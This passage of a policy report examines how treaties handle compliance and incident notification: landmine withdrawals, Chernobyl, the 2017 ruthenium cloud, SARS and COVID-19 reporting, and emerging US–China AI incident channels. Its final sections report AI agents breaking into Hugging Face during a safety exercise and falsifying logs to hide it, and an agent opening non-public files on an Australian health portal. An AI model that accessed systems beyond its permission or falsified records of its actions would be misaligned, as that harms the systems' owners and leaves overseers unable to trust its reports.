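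### When campaigners contradict governments

Yemen shows what such monitoring can add to a government's own reports. In 2002 the government told the other parties that it had destroyed its stockpile. In 2013 journalists and campaigners reported that government troops had laid thousands of mines at Bani Jarmooz, near the capital, during the uprising of 2011. The prime minister's office admitted a violation that November. Yemen's declarations alone would have indicated that the country had few mines left to lay. But the evidence emerged two years after the mines were laid, when villagers had already stepped on them and the president whose forces laid them had left office.

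Campaigners have accused Ukraine too. Human Rights Watch, a founding member of the campaign, reported in January 2023 that Ukrainian rockets had scattered small antipersonnel mines around the city of Izium while Russian forces occupied it.

The Monitor's 2025 edition found "increasing indications" that Ukraine was using antipersonnel mines but called the scale unclear. A year later, the Monitor concluded that Ukraine was both making and using them, including 3D-printed mines and types that drones drop.

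### The record in numbers

The convention has had its best results in destroying stockpiles. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that 94 countries have finished destroying theirs, a total of more than 55 million mines, and that 157 of the 162 parties say they have no stockpile. Greece was due to finish by March 2008 and Ukraine by June 2010, but both still have mines to destroy. Greece began sending its stock to Croatia for destruction in 2024, but the transfers paused in 2025.

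A country with a stockpile of zero may still have mines, because mines kept for training are exempted separately. The 2025 edition lists 62 parties still using this exemption. Bangladesh and Finland each kept more than 12,000 mines, and another 21 parties kept more than 1,000 each. The convention does not specify how many mines a training programme needs.

Clearance takes much longer than the negotiators expected. Thirty-two parties have cleared all their known minefields since 1999, most recently Oman and Croatia. But 26 of the 32 parties that still had clearance deadlines in 2025 had been at work for twenty years or more, at least twice the time the convention originally allows. Thirteen had asked for another extension by October of that year. An extension keeps a country in compliance, so these delays hardly appear in a count of breaches.

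The share of parties sending their annual update has fallen from roughly two-thirds or more in the mid-2000s to closer to half in recent years. Tuvalu has not yet sent its first report. Some missing reports matter little, since UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office, found that only 114 of the 166 parties still had obligations to fulfil. Others leave gaps in the record of mine clearance. Nine parties with minefields to clear either released no land in 2024 or did not report on it.

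Among the convention's parties, the 2026 Monitor firmly accuses only Ukraine's government of recent mine use. Outside the convention, it lists Iran, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia as recent users, and "possibly" the United States. Armed groups also lay mines, many of them homemade, in several countries whose governments obey the ban.

Mines and unexploded weapons killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, about 10 per cent more than in 2024. Half of these casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which have not joined the convention. The total also includes casualties from old mines and leftover shells, so it is a better measure of the remaining harm than of compliance.

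### Five legal exits

No country had left the convention before 2025. On 18 March that year, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended withdrawal, citing the growing military threat to NATO countries that border Russia and Belarus. They wanted their forces to have "flexibility and freedom of choice" in weapons. Finland's government announced on 1 April that it also planned to withdraw, although its prime minister said the country faced no immediate military threat.

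A party that withdraws must notify the UN, explain its reasons and keep to the convention for another six months. If it is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it remains bound until the conflict is over. Estonia gave notice on 27 June 2025, so its six months ended on 27 December. If a war had begun before that date and was still going on, Estonia could not have left until the war ended. A government that fears an invasion and wants mines must therefore leave while it is still at peace.

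| Country | Gave notice | Left | Plans for mines reported by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | None reported |
| Latvia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Buying mines, possibly with EU money |
| Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Talks with Poland and Ukraine about production |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | One million mines, with production from 2028 |
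| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Almost 15 million mines from Polish manufacturers |

The military case for withdrawal was less settled than the ministers implied. Latvia's armed forces had advised against withdrawal in January 2024, and their commander said other weapons were more efficient. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that there was "currently no need" to leave. In 2022 Finland's forces had said they did not regard antipersonnel mines as a critical capability. Russia was already at war with Ukraine when these officers spoke, so growing doubts about American protection in early 2025 may explain the change better than any new finding about mines.

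Adam Ploszka of Amnesty International told a press conference that nobody had produced data showing that antipersonnel mines had stopped Russian troops in Ukraine, according to Portal Obronny (2026), a Polish defence news site. Supporters of withdrawal can point to the dense Russian minefields that slowed Ukraine's counter-offensive in 2023, but those fields also contained antivehicle mines, which the convention allows, so it is hard to tell how much the antipersonnel mines contributed.

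At least 22 parties expressed concern about the withdrawals, as did the African Group, the UN Secretary-General and the International Committee of the Red Cross. Austria said it hoped the five states would recommit to the ban. Even so, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines considered the overall public reaction from other parties "relatively muted". Those parties had no formal penalty to apply, since the convention gave the five the right to withdraw.

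The compliance condition covers only cheating, but a state that wants a forbidden weapon can also leave the agreement. Leaving brings criticism and lost trust, a loss written here as E. The state stays and complies only if its gain g is smaller than both p × L and E. If fear of invasion raises g to 6, while the expected loss from cheating is 8 and the loss from leaving is 3, the state leaves, and heavier penalties for cheating would not keep it in. The Montreal Protocol raises E by restricting trade with outsiders, but the mine convention has no comparable measure.

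### Ukraine's claim to suspend the convention

Ukraine could not leave the convention because it was at war, so on 18 July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the convention until the war ended. The legal basis given in a Ukrainian bill was Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which in rare cases lets a state suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. Ukraine argued that it had joined the mine convention relying on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it.

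The campaign overstates its case when it replies that Article 73 of the Vienna Convention rules this argument out in wartime, because the article only leaves open how the outbreak of hostilities affects treaties. The campaign's other objections are stronger. The mine convention bans use "under any circumstances", allows no reservations and prevents a party at war from completing its withdrawal. Its drafters can hardly have meant to let a government at war escape these obligations by calling its exit a suspension. Several parties objected, and Human Rights Watch maintains that Ukraine remains fully bound.

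At the end of 2026, Ukraine was therefore still a party to the convention and in breach of it, while the other five countries had left. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga had joined since the start of 2025, Lebanon during a conflict.

### Did the norm hold only in safety?

One reading of these events is that states kept the ban only while they had no pressing use for mines. Finland and Poland fit this well. Both waited until 2012 to join, long after most of Europe, partly because they worried about defending their eastern borders, and both left once those worries grew. The selection problem also supports this reading, since many of the countries that most valued mines never joined.

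Norway also borders Russia, but it stayed in the convention and criticised the withdrawals. Colombia's government has also kept to the ban through a long war against armed groups that lay mines. These cases suggest that a threat makes withdrawal more likely but not inevitable. But Norway's border with Russia is short and in the far north, and Colombia was not facing invasion, so both have had less reason than Poland to want mines.

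The way the five countries left the convention is some evidence that they respected the law. Their governments put the question to their parliaments, gave notice and accepted six more months under the ban, whereas the Soviet Union secretly built germ weapons while remaining a party to the treaty against them. But this evidence is weaker than it first appears, because hidden violation was never a practical alternative for these countries. A border minefield deters an invader only if the invader knows about it, and a democracy could hardly order millions of mines in secret.

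Their withdrawals also show that compliance is different from effectiveness. Since 20 February 2026, the convention has no longer stopped Poland from making antipersonnel mines. If Poland buys all the mines it plans to, it will own more than a quarter as many as all the parties together have destroyed, and the purchases will not have broken the convention.

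## Nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks: the duty to notify

The agreements covered so far mainly prohibit actions, such as laying mines or making CFCs. The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident and the International Health Regulations rely instead on incident notification, a duty to tell other states or a common body promptly about a dangerous event. The Regulations require 196 states to report outbreaks that might spread across borders. A state can break the duty to notify by saying nothing, and it may be tempted to, because its neighbours may respond to the news by closing their borders.

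### How Sweden learned of Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not warn other countries. Two days later, radiation monitors at the gate of Sweden's Forsmark nuclear power station sounded an alarm as employees were leaving. The managers suspected their own plant was the source and evacuated everyone they could spare.

The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) reports that the institute heard about the alarm at around 10 a.m. At 12.15 the news reached a defence laboratory that ran air samplers designed to detect nuclear tests. The mix of radioactive substances on its latest Stockholm filter pointed to a reactor accident, and weather records showed that the air had come from the western Soviet Union. By about 1 p.m. the laboratory had named five candidate sites, including Chernobyl.

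Sweden's embassy in Moscow asked the Soviet authorities whether there had been an accident, and they denied it twice that day, according to the Kyiv Post. They acknowledged it that evening, according to the Geological Survey of Sweden's *Airborne gamma radiation measurements after the Chernobyl accident*. The denial lasted only hours because other countries had instruments that Moscow did not control.

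### What the nuclear convention requires

Before Chernobyl, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had only non-binding guidelines on reporting accidents. *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006), a joint report by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) and the IAEA, describes how governments replaced them with a binding convention after only four months of negotiation. The convention took effect in October 1986. The NEA counts 136 parties, including four international organisations.

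Under Article 1 of the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, a state must report an accident if it meets three conditions:

- it involves a listed facility or activity, such as a reactor "wherever located", a fuel or waste plant, or the transport of nuclear fuel;
- radioactive material has escaped or is likely to;
- the material has crossed a border or may do so, and could matter for radiation safety in another state.

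The convention gives no figure for how much radiation would matter, so the state that had the accident makes the first judgement. Nuclear weapons are not on the convention's list, though Article 3 lets states report other accidents voluntarily.

The state must notify the IAEA and any countries that may be affected "forthwith", which is not defined in hours. The notice must give the nature, time and place of the accident. The state must then promptly send what it knows about the cause, the amount and composition of the release, the weather, and any measures to protect the public.

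The convention has no procedure for dealing with a state that stays silent. The IAEA passes on the notifications it receives but has no power under the convention to demand one or to visit the site. Other parties can open a dispute, but they can take it to arbitration or the International Court of Justice only if talks fail for a year, and a radioactive cloud disperses in days. States can also opt out of both arbitration and the court when they join, as Eritrea did, according to the IAEA's list of declarations. To raise the chance of detection, one clause allows the IAEA to help a country without nuclear activities plan a radiation monitoring system if it borders a nuclear state that has not joined.

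### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

On 2 October 2017, a laboratory in Milan told the Ring of Five, an informal network of European radiation scientists, that it had found ruthenium-106 in the air. This radioactive metal forms in nuclear fuel, and doctors use small amounts to treat eye tumours. Laboratories in Austria, the Czech Republic and Norway reported it later that day. On 7 October the IAEA asked 43 member states for measurements and possible sources, and none reported an accident.

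France's radiation safety institute, IRSN, tried to locate the source by dividing a map of Europe into equal squares, simulating a release from each one, and comparing the results with 368 measurements from 28 countries. It scored each square by the share of simulated values within a factor of two of the measured ones. IRSN's *Detection of ruthenium 106 in France and in Europe* (2017) reported on 9 November that the best match lay between the Volga and the Urals, in Russia. It estimated the release at 100 to 300 terabecquerels (a terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays a second).

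*Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* (Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues, 2019) compiles more than 1,100 measurements of air and about 200 of fallout, and uses them to rule out other explanations. A reactor accident would have released many radioactive substances, but the filters caught only ruthenium in unusual amounts. A satellite that burned up would have left more ruthenium at high altitude, but mountain stations measured less than stations below them. Romania recorded the highest level in Europe, but ruthenium reached many stations there at about the same time, which meant that the cloud was already some 600 kilometres wide and had come from far away.

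They then traced the air backwards. Two of the paths they calculated for air that reached the Romanian town of Zimnicea on 30 September passed close to Mayak, a nuclear complex in the southern Urals, on 25 or 26 September. Mayak reprocesses spent fuel by dissolving it to recover the useful parts.

The ruthenium also indicated roughly when the fuel had left a reactor. Some filters held traces of ruthenium-103, which has a half-life of 39 days, compared with 372 days for ruthenium-106. The ratio of the first to the second therefore halves about every 44 days. The measured ratio, 2.7 to 10,000, suggested that the fuel had left a reactor only 530 to 590 days earlier, whereas plants normally let it cool for at least three years. Masson and colleagues suggest that the fuel may have been processed early to make an unusually intense source of radioactive cerium that an Italian physics laboratory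 needed. Such a source is easier to make from fresher fuel, and Mayak was the only potential supplier.

In *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020) measured the proportions of stable forms of ruthenium in a filter from Vienna. These proportions depend on how a reactor used its fuel. They matched spent fuel from a Russian type of civilian power reactor and did not fit the production of plutonium for weapons. The researchers concluded that the release had most likely come from Mayak.

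### What Russia said

On 9 October, regional authorities in the Urals ruled out a local release. In November, Russia's weather service published its own measurements of ruthenium in the region. According to The Moscow Times (2017), the environment ministry accused the service of an "incompetent evaluation" that had spread false information, and stressed that the levels were safe. The Mayak Production Association denied being the source and said it had not separated ruthenium-106 from spent fuel for many years. In December, officials suggested a satellite as the source.

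Russia also set up a commission with foreign experts, announcing it on 24 November, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The commission met twice in early 2018 and found too little data to confirm any explanation. A Russian inspector told the commission that he had visited Mayak in November and seen nothing unusual.

Some evidence supports Mayak's denial. A senior official at Russia's Nuclear Safety Institute argued that a release there would have left enormous concentrations of ruthenium in the surrounding soil. A French campaign group took eight soil samples around the complex, no closer than about 16 kilometres, and found elevated ruthenium in only one. Masson and colleagues concede that this is less than one might expect from a major release, although so few samples could have missed the cloud's path. The evidence that the release came from the southern Urals is therefore very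 strong, but the evidence that it came from Mayak itself is somewhat weaker. An inspector with access to the plant's records and filters could probably have settled the question quickly.

Even if the ruthenium came from Mayak, Russia could argue that it had no duty to report the release. The convention had bound Moscow since January 1987, but it covers only releases that could matter for safety in another state, and the levels in Europe were harmless. But IRSN calculated that a similar accident in France would have required measures to protect people within a few kilometres and put food over legal limits for radioactivity for tens of kilometres. The convention also covers releases that "may" cross a border, and whoever was responsible could not have known at first where the wind and rain would take the ruthenium. No government is known to have brought a formal dispute, so nobody has ruled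 on the question.

In terms of the compliance condition, other states were almost certain to detect a cloud this large but less likely to prove which plant had released it, and the loss from being caught was mostly embarrassment.

A smaller accident in 2019 showed how a government can also limit the data other countries receive. On 8 August an explosion at a naval test site near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed five employees of Rosatom, the state nuclear company. Rosatom said they had been working on a radioisotope power source for a missile engine. American officials later said that a nuclear reaction had occurred while the Russians were recovering a nuclear-powered missile from the sea. Within days, several Russian stations in the nuclear test ban treaty's monitoring network stopped sending data. Russia replied that sharing the data was voluntary. Radiation rose briefly in a nearby city,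 but no measurement showed a danger to another country, so this case too might fall outside the convention.

### SARS and the old health rules

Until 2007, the international rules on reporting outbreaks covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. So China had no duty to tell anyone when people in Guangdong province began to fall ill with a new form of pneumonia, later named SARS, in November 2002.

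The World Health Organization (WHO) heard about the SARS outbreak on 10 February 2003 in an email from the son of a former employee, who said a strange disease had killed more than a hundred people. Users of ProMED, an email service for outbreak reports, were asking about it too. WHO asked the Chinese government, which replied the next day that Guangdong had recorded 305 cases and five deaths. Later that month a sick doctor from Guangdong stayed at a hotel in Hong Kong and infected other guests, who carried the virus to Canada, Singapore and Vietnam. China did not let a WHO team into Guangdong until early April.

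That month a retired military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists that hospitals in Beijing were hiding cases. On 20 April the government raised its count for the city from 37 to 339 and dismissed the health minister and the mayor. WHO counted 8,096 cases and 774 deaths in the epidemic.

WHO had acted on unofficial reports, issued a global alert and advised people not to travel to certain places, though the rules gave it no clear authority to do so. Its members approved of most of this and wrote much of it into the new International Health Regulations of 2005, which took effect in June 2007.

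### The four questions and the 24-hour limits

The new regulations cover any event that might become an international health emergency, including chemical and radiation accidents. Four diseases always count: smallpox, wild polio, SARS and human influenza of a new type. For other events, a government answers four questions:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
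3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

A government should assess urgent reports within 48 hours. If the answer to any two of the four questions is yes, it must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. For a cluster of severe pneumonia with no known cause, the answers to the first two questions, whether the event is serious and whether it is unusual, would normally be yes before anyone knew whether the disease was contagious. The fourth question is whether there is a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions, so a government must report some events partly because reporting them might be expensive.

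Article 9 allows WHO to use reports from other sources, such as news sites, doctors and foreign governments. WHO says that more than 60 per cent of first outbreak reports come through unofficial channels. WHO must ask the government concerned for confirmation, and Article 10 gives that government 24 hours to reply and supply the information it has. If the government refuses WHO's offer of help and the danger is great enough, WHO may tell other states what it knows.

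| | Nuclear convention | Health regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether an event is reportable | The state where it happened | The same, using four set questions |
| Deadline | "Forthwith" | 24 hours after assessment |
| Unofficial reports | No provision | WHO may use them and seek confirmation |
| Duty to answer a query about an unreported event | None | Within 24 hours |
| Visits | No right | Only if the state agrees |
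| Fixed penalty for silence | None | None |

These powers still fall well short of inspection. WHO can question a government but cannot enter a hospital, take samples or read patients' records without permission, so it has to judge the government's answer using evidence that the government mostly controls. Foreign scientists who went to Wuhan in early 2021 to study the origins of COVID-19 asked for the raw data on 174 early patients but received only summaries. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group found that the evidence favoured a natural origin, but the group could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not supplied the information needed to investigate one.

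### The first weeks of COVID-19

The main official account is *COVID-19: Make It the Last Pandemic* (2021), by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, led the panel, which WHO set up at its members' request. A separate committee reviewed how the regulations had worked.

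| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 December 2019 | Wuhan's health authority sends hospitals urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown cause, and they leak online |
| 31 December | The authority publishes a bulletin on 27 cases. WHO finds it and also picks up a ProMED report |
| 1 January 2020 | WHO asks China for confirmation |
| 3 January | China replies that there are 44 cases |
| 11 January | Chinese scientists publish the virus's genome |
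| 20 January | China confirms that the virus spreads between people |
| 22–23 January | WHO's emergency committee meets and splits |
| 30 January | WHO declares an international emergency |

The provision on unofficial reports worked as its drafters had hoped. WHO learned of the outbreak from the internet within about a day of the Wuhan notices, whereas it had taken nearly three months to learn of SARS. China answered WHO's query, but after the 24-hour limit.

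The rules did much less to reveal what Chinese officials and scientists already knew. Several Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by the first days of January, a week or more before anyone published the genome. Police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the disease. Wuhan announced no new cases for about ten days while the city and province held their annual political meetings. The secrecy may have begun with local officials who feared their superiors, in which case the national government also lacked information that the regulations required it to report.

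A model by Shengjie Lai and colleagues (2020) suggests why those weeks mattered. They estimate that China would have had 66 per cent fewer cases by the end of February if it had introduced its controls one week earlier, and 95 per cent fewer if it had done so three weeks earlier. The estimates assume that officials would have acted on earlier information, which other countries' experience casts doubt on. The panel thought WHO could have declared an emergency on 22 January, eight days sooner than it did. But the panel also called February 2020 a lost month, because most governments waited to see what would happen even after the declaration.

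The panel recommended that WHO be able to publish information about dangerous outbreaks without a government's approval and send investigators at short notice. Governments have not given WHO a right of entry.

### The penalty for honesty

Governments have long known that reporting an outbreak can cost them trade and tourism. *Impediments to Global Surveillance of Infectious Diseases* (Cash and Narasimhan, 2000) examines the 1991 cholera epidemic in Peru and the 1994 plague outbreak in India. Other countries blocked food imports, cancelled flights and warned tourists away, often with little medical reason. Common estimates put Peru's losses at about $770 million and India's at close to $2 billion.

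The 2005 regulations were meant to prevent such overreaction. A government that restricts travel or trade more than WHO advises must have scientific grounds, and it must explain any serious restriction to WHO within 48 hours of imposing it. WHO can ask the government to reconsider but cannot overrule it. Rhymer and Speare (2017) found that 58 countries exceeded or disregarded WHO's travel advice during the West African Ebola epidemic of 2013 to 2016. WHO also advised against travel restrictions when it declared the COVID-19 emergency. By 27 February 2020, 38 countries had reported measures to WHO that significantly interfered with international traffic, and others had imposed such measures without reporting them.

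The clearest recent case is South Africa, whose scientists identified the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus in November 2021. The government told WHO and the public within days. Britain began suspending flights from southern Africa almost at once, and the European Union and the United States followed with their own restrictions. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the restrictions punished the country for its skill in genetic sequencing. Dutch scientists then found Omicron in samples taken in the Netherlands before South Africa's announcement.

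Travel bans can make sense for the country that imposes them. Chinazzi and colleagues (2020) estimated that early travel restrictions cut the COVID-19 cases that China exported by nearly 80 per cent until mid-February. But they found that even very heavy restrictions would only modestly slow the epidemic unless countries also reduced transmission at home. A ban gives the government that imposes it a short delay, but it also discourages honest reporting of the next outbreak, which harms everyone.

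Suppose a state that promptly reports an outbreak loses 10 from bans but receives 2 in foreign aid. By staying silent, it saves 8, so g = 8. If others discover the outbreak anyway, it loses the same 10 plus 5 in lost trust, so L = 15. Under the compliance condition, it will report only if the chance of discovery exceeds 8/15, or about 0.53. If other countries halved their restrictions, g would fall to 3 and L to 10, and the threshold would drop to 0.3. In most treaties g comes from the forbidden act itself, but here much of it comes from how the other parties treat states that comply.

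*Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2011) complicates this logic by modeling a report as a signal to trading partners. A country loses less by reporting an outbreak if its partners already restrict trade because they suspect it is hiding one. Better testing may discourage reporting, because a more reliable report brings harsher restrictions.

It is harder to show that fear of bans has delayed many reports, because most of the evidence shows that honest countries suffered, and governments that conceal outbreaks seldom explain why. In both Chinese cases, officials also had domestic reasons for silence, and reducing the losses that follow an international report would not have removed those. Fear of trade losses is probably one important cause of late reports among several.

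### Remedies and the amendments of 2025

Unofficial surveillance has been the most successful remedy so far because it makes states less likely to benefit from staying silent. But it works best where people can speak freely and use the internet. It also tends to reveal that something is wrong before it reveals what the problem is, as with the ruthenium cloud.

Attempts to pay affected countries have done less. In 2017 the World Bank launched a scheme, financed partly by selling bonds to investors, that would pay poor countries during a pandemic. The conditions for payment included a minimum number of deaths, spread to a second country and a wait of twelve weeks, so a government deciding whether to report its first twenty cases could expect no money from it. The scheme released about $196 million for COVID-19 in April 2020, three months after WHO had declared an emergency, and the Bank did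 not renew it.

Trade in animals offers a more promising model. Under World Trade Organization rules, members must recognise disease-free areas within a country, so a state that reports bird flu in one region can often keep exporting poultry from the rest. That lowers g directly. This approach is harder to apply to people, who move more than farm animals and may carry a virus before they have symptoms.

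WHO's members amended the health regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect on 19 September 2025. The amendments created a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and a financing mechanism to help poorer countries detect and respond to outbreaks. A new committee of states supports implementation but cannot punish anyone. In 2022 the United States proposed giving governments 48 hours to accept or refuse an offer of help from WHO, including a visit. The final amendments did not include that deadline, and WHO still needs a state's consent to investigate on its territory.

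The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, under a different president, and left WHO in January 2026. Its health secretary and secretary of state argued that the amendments used vague language and threatened American sovereignty. The sovereignty objection looks overstated, because the amendments gave WHO no power to order lockdowns or travel bans. Italy and a few other states also rejected them. States that rejected the amendments but remain in WHO keep their duties under the 2005 text, including the duty to report within 24 hours.

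## AI agreements made so far

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, but neither promised to use it. The nuclear and health notification rules do require governments to report, although nobody can force them to.

Other AI agreements are similarly limited. One is a human rights treaty from the Council of Europe, and the rest are political statements by governments or pledges by companies. None creates a central verifier with the right to inspect a laboratory or a military command. The table leaves out the declarations from AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, because they mostly record shared concerns and contain few commitments that a country could break.

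| Agreement | What the parties promised | Who reports | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China nuclear statement, November 2024 | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing specified |
| US–China incident channel, September 2026 | A line for communicating about AI incidents | Either government, if it chooses | Nobody | Nothing specified |
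| US–China military understanding, November 2026, as American officials describe it | No major military operation without a human involved | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing specified |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Each party, within two years of joining and then periodically | A conference of the parties, and oversight bodies at home | Talks between the parties, and remedies in national law |
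| Military AI declaration, February 2026 | Human responsibility for AI weapons, with testing and clear chains of command | States that choose to share information | Nobody | Nothing specified |
| Autonomous weapons decision, November 2026 | To pursue an accord by 2028 | Nobody yet | Nobody yet | Nothing yet |
| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework, 2025 | AI developers describe how they manage risks | Companies that volunteer | Nobody | Nothing specified |
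| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | Publish a safety framework, and hold back any model whose risks exceed its limits | Each company | Researchers and campaigners, unofficially | Criticism |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board review | Each company | An auditor the company hires, and its own board | Nothing in law |

### Human control of nuclear decisions

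China and the United States held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in Woodside, California, in 2023. A follow-up meeting between officials in Geneva in May 2024 went poorly. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026) that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to American limits on chip exports. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser at the time, thought Beijing saw any American proposal to restrict a technology as a trap.

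That November in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that China's official summary of the meeting included the same point.

The sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is less than some accounts suggest. The Los Angeles Times, for example, describes an accord to keep AI out of the weapons' command and control. If a program reads radar data, warns a president that missiles are ten minutes away and recommends a launch, a human still makes the decision, but the program has largely shaped it. Other countries could not tell whether either government uses such a program, because this software is among the most secret a state has.

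The selection problem applies here too. The United States had already committed in its 2022 nuclear policy review to keeping a human "in the loop" for these decisions, and few leaders would want to give up the power to launch. With g near zero, both countries will probably keep the promise, and would probably have acted the same way without it. The agreement's value was mainly diplomatic, because it showed that the two governments could agree on something about AI. Sullivan called it a "breaking of the seal" and urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but the administration showed little interest until 2026.

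### The incident channel

The administration's attitude changed in the spring of 2026, after the American company Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that Anthropic restricted access to it. The model alarmed American and Chinese officials, and before President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May they quietly discussed reviving the idea of an emergency line. On 21 September, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reported a proposal for alerts about incidents that threaten national security.

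Xi visited Washington later that week, and each government published its own account of what the leaders had agreed. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American text, which announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares this with the Chinese text, which is almost identical but uses "AI" throughout. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and has told his government to write "super intelligence" instead. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the new term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

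The difference is harmless for now, since Trump uses "superintelligence" to mean all AI. But researchers have long used the word for a system far more capable than any human, and a future American official who wanted to avoid reporting an incident could argue that an ordinary model did not qualify.

The texts are announcements, and no signed agreement behind them has been made public. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) observed in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), the Chinese and U.S. militaries agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

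In November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent expected the next talks to cover a direct alert channel for serious incidents and an exchange of methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But after the leaders met again in Shenzhen, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" such a mechanism, and that its scope and operation were still unclear. That is weaker than the September promise to establish one. Neither government has announced that the channel is working.

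### What the two governments have not defined

Neither text defines an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the word covers a stolen model, an intrusion that uses AI or a market crash. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) gaining unauthorised access to websites or other systems in either country. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also interviewed by VOA, expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

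If an American agent got into a Chinese ministry's files and did no damage, Washington would have to report it under Triolo's threshold but probably not under Chan's. A low threshold would produce more alerts and more embarrassment, but a high one might leave the line unused for years, so that nobody knows how to use it when something serious happens.

Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separated deliberate attacks that use AI from accidents and unexpected behaviour during research. Governments may find research accidents harder to report than attacks. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. China might badly want to know about such an event, since similar agents could reach Chinese systems next. But an alert would also reveal to China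 what the newest American models can do.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements also do not identify who would staff the channel or explain what would happen after an alert. Triolo thinks each side would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in its existing AI safety institution. Sisson adds that both leaders should be told quickly of any incident affecting nuclear command systems.

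What happens after an alert may matter most. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, asked how either government would assure the other that an AI intrusion was not a deliberate attack. Calling it an accident would not be enough, because an attacker would say the same. The government that sent the alert might have to stop the agent while the other side watched, or hand over logs of the agent's actions. Those logs could also show how a company builds and controls its models, which raises the same trade-off between transparency and security as in arms control. Triolo likewise thinks that how long the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

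An emergency line also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China declined the call, even though a line existed.

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most the two governments' relationship would allow. He still thought the talks could help each government understand the risks.

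### The Australian portal

A recent incident shows how much a duty to notify would have to change current practice, though it did not involve China or any known damage. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal for health data. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, at least 72 days after the incident and possibly more than three months.

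If the health regulations' limits of 48 hours to assess an event and 24 hours to report it had applied to OpenAI, Australia would have heard within three days of the company learning of the access. That would have been about a week sooner if OpenAI learned on 31 August, or 37 days sooner if it learned on 1 August. At least a month passed before anyone at OpenAI knew, and a deadline that starts when the company finds out would not have shortened that delay. To shorten it, a rule would have to make companies keep records of what their agents do and review them promptly.

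International notification rules also bind governments, but in this case a company held the information. Triolo told VOA that both the United States and China would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. California has had such a law in force since January 2026. It gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, but its definition centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so an incident in which an agent only read some files probably wouldn't count. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets shorter limits for some events, including five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. Those reports go to the EU's AI Office, and neither the code nor the Californian law requires anyone to notify Australia.

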